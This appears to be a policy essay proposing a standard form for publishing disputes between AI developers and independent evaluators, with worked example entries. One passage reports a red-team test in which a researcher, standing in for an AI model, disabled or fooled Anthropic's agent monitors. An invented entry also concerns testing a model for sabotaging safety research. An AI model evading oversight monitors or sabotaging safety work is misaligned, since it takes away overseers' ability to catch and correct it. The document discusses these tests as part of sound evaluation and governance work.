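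| 9. Editing rights and payment | Who could edit, delay or block the evaluator's text, and any money, credits, job offers or close personal ties | An evaluator's silence means little if the developer could have blocked an objection. |
| 10. Evaluator's signed statement | "This description is fair", "fair except for ..." or "not fair" | Developers will take more care if the evaluator can contradict them on the same page. |

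The evaluator would write its conclusion and statement and decide whether a difference is material. The developer would write its conclusion and reply. They would fill in the other fields together and print both versions of any field they could not agree on. The developer would open the entry when it first gave the evaluator access, so that it could not wait for the result before deciding whether to include an entry.

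*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* contains the closest existing proposal. It would keep unresolved disputes visible in the full assessment record, which goes to the company and the body that supervises evaluators. Each evaluation would also produce a short public statement with required sections on its scope, overall result and limitations, but not on disputes. A legislator could therefore read the public statement without learning that there had been a dispute.

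METR already uses a one-sentence version of the redactions field. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* begins by stating that, except where noted, the four participating companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence METR disclosed.

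The access field needs separate lines for the model, the information and the time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish these three aspects and combine them into three levels. At the lowest level, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers, but gets very little other information. At the middle level, it can also see some of the model's internal workings and gets substantial information. At the highest, it has full access to the model, including the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information. A single level would not describe METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, which combined extensive internal data with no use of the unreleased models. Time also varies widely, and Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet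 4.5.

An entry can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an evaluator could state in the first field that its finding applies only until the developer gives the model new tools.

The field on editing rights should show readers whether the developer could do more than comment on a draft. It isn't meant to discourage comments, which can be useful. Jurkovic and colleagues improved part of their method and some wording after feedback from Anthropic. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it, and the field would help readers check whether they are.

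### When there is no disagreement, or no report

An evaluator that agrees with the developer still needs an entry, because "no disagreement" after four days without the model's reasoning is much weaker than the same words after two months with full access. An invented example shows how short it can be:

> From 3 to 28 March, Evaluator E tested whether the version of Model A now on sale could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. E could read the model's reasoning and use a version without safeguards, and the developer refused none of its requests. E agrees with the developer's measurements, its evidence and its conclusion that the risk is low (90 per cent confidence). The developer did not ask E about thresholds or the decision to release. It paid E a fixed fee, could correct facts but not block publication, and redacted nothing. E states that this description is fair.

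The developer could report "no disagreement" only if the evaluator had answered "agree" to every question it was asked. An evaluator that lacked the evidence to decide would answer "cannot tell". *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that insufficient evidence should be a valid result, so that a company cannot improve its assessment by withholding information.

Some evaluations end before the evaluator publishes anything. The developer would then print an entry like this one, also invented:

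> Evaluator F had access to Model B from 3 to 14 March to test whether the model would sabotage safety research. The developer ended the evaluation on 14 March, after F had sent it preliminary findings. The developer had the right to block publication and did so. F states that this description is fair, except that it omits F's request for two more weeks.

Readers learn from this entry that findings exist and who stopped them from appearing, but not what F found, so the entry gives away no secrets. It can also give the reason, which will often be ordinary, such as an evaluator running out of staff. If the model is still secret, the developer could hold the entry until it releases the model or publishes its next risk report, whichever comes first.

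### The threshold dispute of 2026

The entry below covers the dispute over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI development.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model version and dates | The models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November. |
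| 2. Question asked | Did the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report reach the right conclusions about risk and about the threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI? |
| 3. Access given and refused | *Model:* METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. *Information:* the private version of the risk report, about 15 interviews, and data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could refuse requests, and dropped one planned check on how it divided its computing power. *Time:* eleven weeks. |
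| 4. Evaluator's conclusion | The risk of a catastrophe was low, but "it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". |
| 5. Developer's conclusion | In public, AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, the central estimate was just below 2, and the true figure might have been higher. |
| 6. Kind and materiality of the difference | *Overall conclusion:* agree. *Threshold:* disagree with the public wording; cannot tell which side of 2 the figure was on. *Measurement, evidence and decision:* for METR to complete. Material, because Anthropic plans to finish several safeguards by the time it reaches the threshold. |
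| 7. Redactions | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its wider assessment. Much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. |
| 8. Developer's reply | Anthropic broadly agrees with the wider assessment. It has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its letter to MPs did not say whether it had already done so. |
| 9. Editing rights and payment | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had. METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. |
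| 10. Evaluator's signed statement | Blank. Only METR can complete this field. |

The threshold answer was the hardest to fill in. METR objected to a public sentence that placed the figure below 2, but it did not claim that the models had crossed the threshold. So "disagree" alone would be too strong, and "cannot tell" alone would leave out METR's objection. The form must let an evaluator give both answers and explain them in a few words.

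Almost everything else in the entry was public by December, but it was scattered across two METR reports, a letter to a parliamentary committee, a filing to investors and commentary such as Brinsa's and Bot Mutiny's. Few legislators would have read them all. They could have read this:

> METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, a warning level that Anthropic publicly said it had not reached. Anthropic's private estimate was just below that level. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's view because Anthropic removed much of the evidence.

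The statement begins with the agreement so that nobody mistakes the dispute for a warning of imminent disaster. It includes the private estimate because that estimate changes the meaning of "not yet".

### What the form would have changed in the other cases

For Claude Opus 4, the first field would have shown that Apollo tested an early snapshot, not the model Anthropic released. The reply field would have shown that Apollo had not tested the repairs. The card already contains both facts, but a reader has to put them together.

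METR could have given its verdict on the February 2026 risk report in two lines of the form, with "agree" for the overall conclusion and "disagree" for the evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the entries would have been "cannot tell" for the time horizon and "agree" for the threshold. METR could have signed the description in the Mythos 5 card as "fair except for" the missing upper limit. The form might have helped Google DeepMind's reviewers before they began, because someone would have had to define "severe harm" when putting the question in writing.

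Even with the form, a reviewer who saw only Anthropic's February 2026 risk report could have signed an entry as fair without knowing about the missing survey answer.

### Whether developers would still let evaluators in

Developers invite most of their evaluators, and they could respond to the form by inviting fewer. Mowshowitz accepted a similar trade-off in discussing METR's November assessment. He would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to put up with them if there would otherwise be no report. Charnock and colleagues also note that deep access requires safeguards, and companies may lack staff with the time or experience to run them.

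The entry would add very little work, so its main drawback for a developer is embarrassment. Suppose that readers currently learn the evaluator's real view in half of all evaluations. If the form showed it every time, readers would learn it more often than now as long as developers cut the number of evaluations by less than half. This calculation overstates the form's benefit, because evaluators also help developers fix problems in private, and fewer evaluations would mean less of that help.

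Two additions to the statement would discourage developers from shutting evaluators out. A developer that invited nobody would have to print "No outside organisation evaluated this model" in place of the entries. A developer that gave an evaluator very little access would have to list the requests it had refused. Neither would stop a developer that did not mind looking secretive.

*Key Institutional Considerations* reports that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, which will make it harder for them to avoid criticism by not hiring evaluators. Where outside evaluation remains voluntary, evaluators risk losing access, so it makes sense to try the form first with developers that already host embedded evaluators. That risk doesn't justify forgoing the form entirely, since Anthropic has already given METR deep access and the right to disclose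 redactions.

### Whether evaluators would slant their findings

Evaluators might soften their objections to protect future access or friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. The form could make softening worse, because signing "disagree" on a public page is more confrontational than adding a hedge to page 50 of a card.

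Others might exaggerate, because an evaluator funded by donations, as METR is, could gain attention by finding something alarming. METR's estimate of a doubling does not look like an exaggeration, since its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. But this is only one case, and other evaluators may behave differently.

An evaluator can also mislead readers by reporting only half of a finding. METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Readers could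 be frightened or reassured depending on which half they saw. Both halves fit easily into 100 words, and the developer could add in its reply whichever one the evaluator left out.

Fixing the question in advance would also make it harder for an evaluator to look for a more dramatic or more comfortable result after seeing the data. Over several years, readers could compare entries and notice an evaluator that always agreed or always objected. Neither safeguard would help much with the first few entries, so readers would have to judge those mainly by the evaluator's reasons and its ties to the developer.

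### Trivial disputes and weak evaluators

The entry would include at most three material objections, because a long list of minor ones could hide an important one. For METR's first review of Anthropic, it would list the three significant issues and note that the full review contains nine minor ones. An evaluator with more than three material objections would have to rank them and put the rest in its own report. The developer could argue in its reply that an objection was trivial, but could not delete it.

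The form would also give an inexperienced evaluator as much space as an expert. Readers may then give the two equal weight, much as people misjudged the balance of opinion among economists when they read one comment from each side. The access field would help a little by showing that an evaluator had spent four days on its work, but it would not show whether the evaluator was competent.

Others would have to judge an evaluator's competence. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use designated evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests testing individual evaluators' skills, as forensic laboratories do. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would oversee AI auditors as the PCAOB oversees company auditors. An entry could list any official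 designation next to the evaluator's name.

A weak evaluator is probably more dangerous when it agrees with the developer than when it objects. The developer has every reason to answer a bad objection, and can do so on the same page, but it has no such reason to question a careless endorsement. This is another reason to give full details even when there is no disagreement.

### Whether secrets could leak

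Charnock and colleagues describe several ways evaluators could expose a developer's secrets. An evaluator that can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word might work out the model's size and design. An evaluator that works for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and list safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, rooms where evaluators read documents on site, and logs of who opened which file.

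METR (2026) counted both of its recent security incidents as near-misses. In one, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed.

But these risks come from giving an evaluator access, so a developer takes them whether or not it later publishes a disagreement. The entry needs to state only the conclusion and the kind of dispute. For example, METR's summary of its test of Anthropic's monitors gave the result without explaining how the researcher had fooled them.

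A few disagreements would be dangerous to publish even in outline. If an evaluator believed that a particular safeguard did not work, naming the safeguard could show attackers where to look. The entry could then state only that the evaluator had a material objection about safeguards, and give a date by which the developer would publish the rest. The evaluator would sign that version too, and could write "not fair" if it thought the developer was using security as an excuse.
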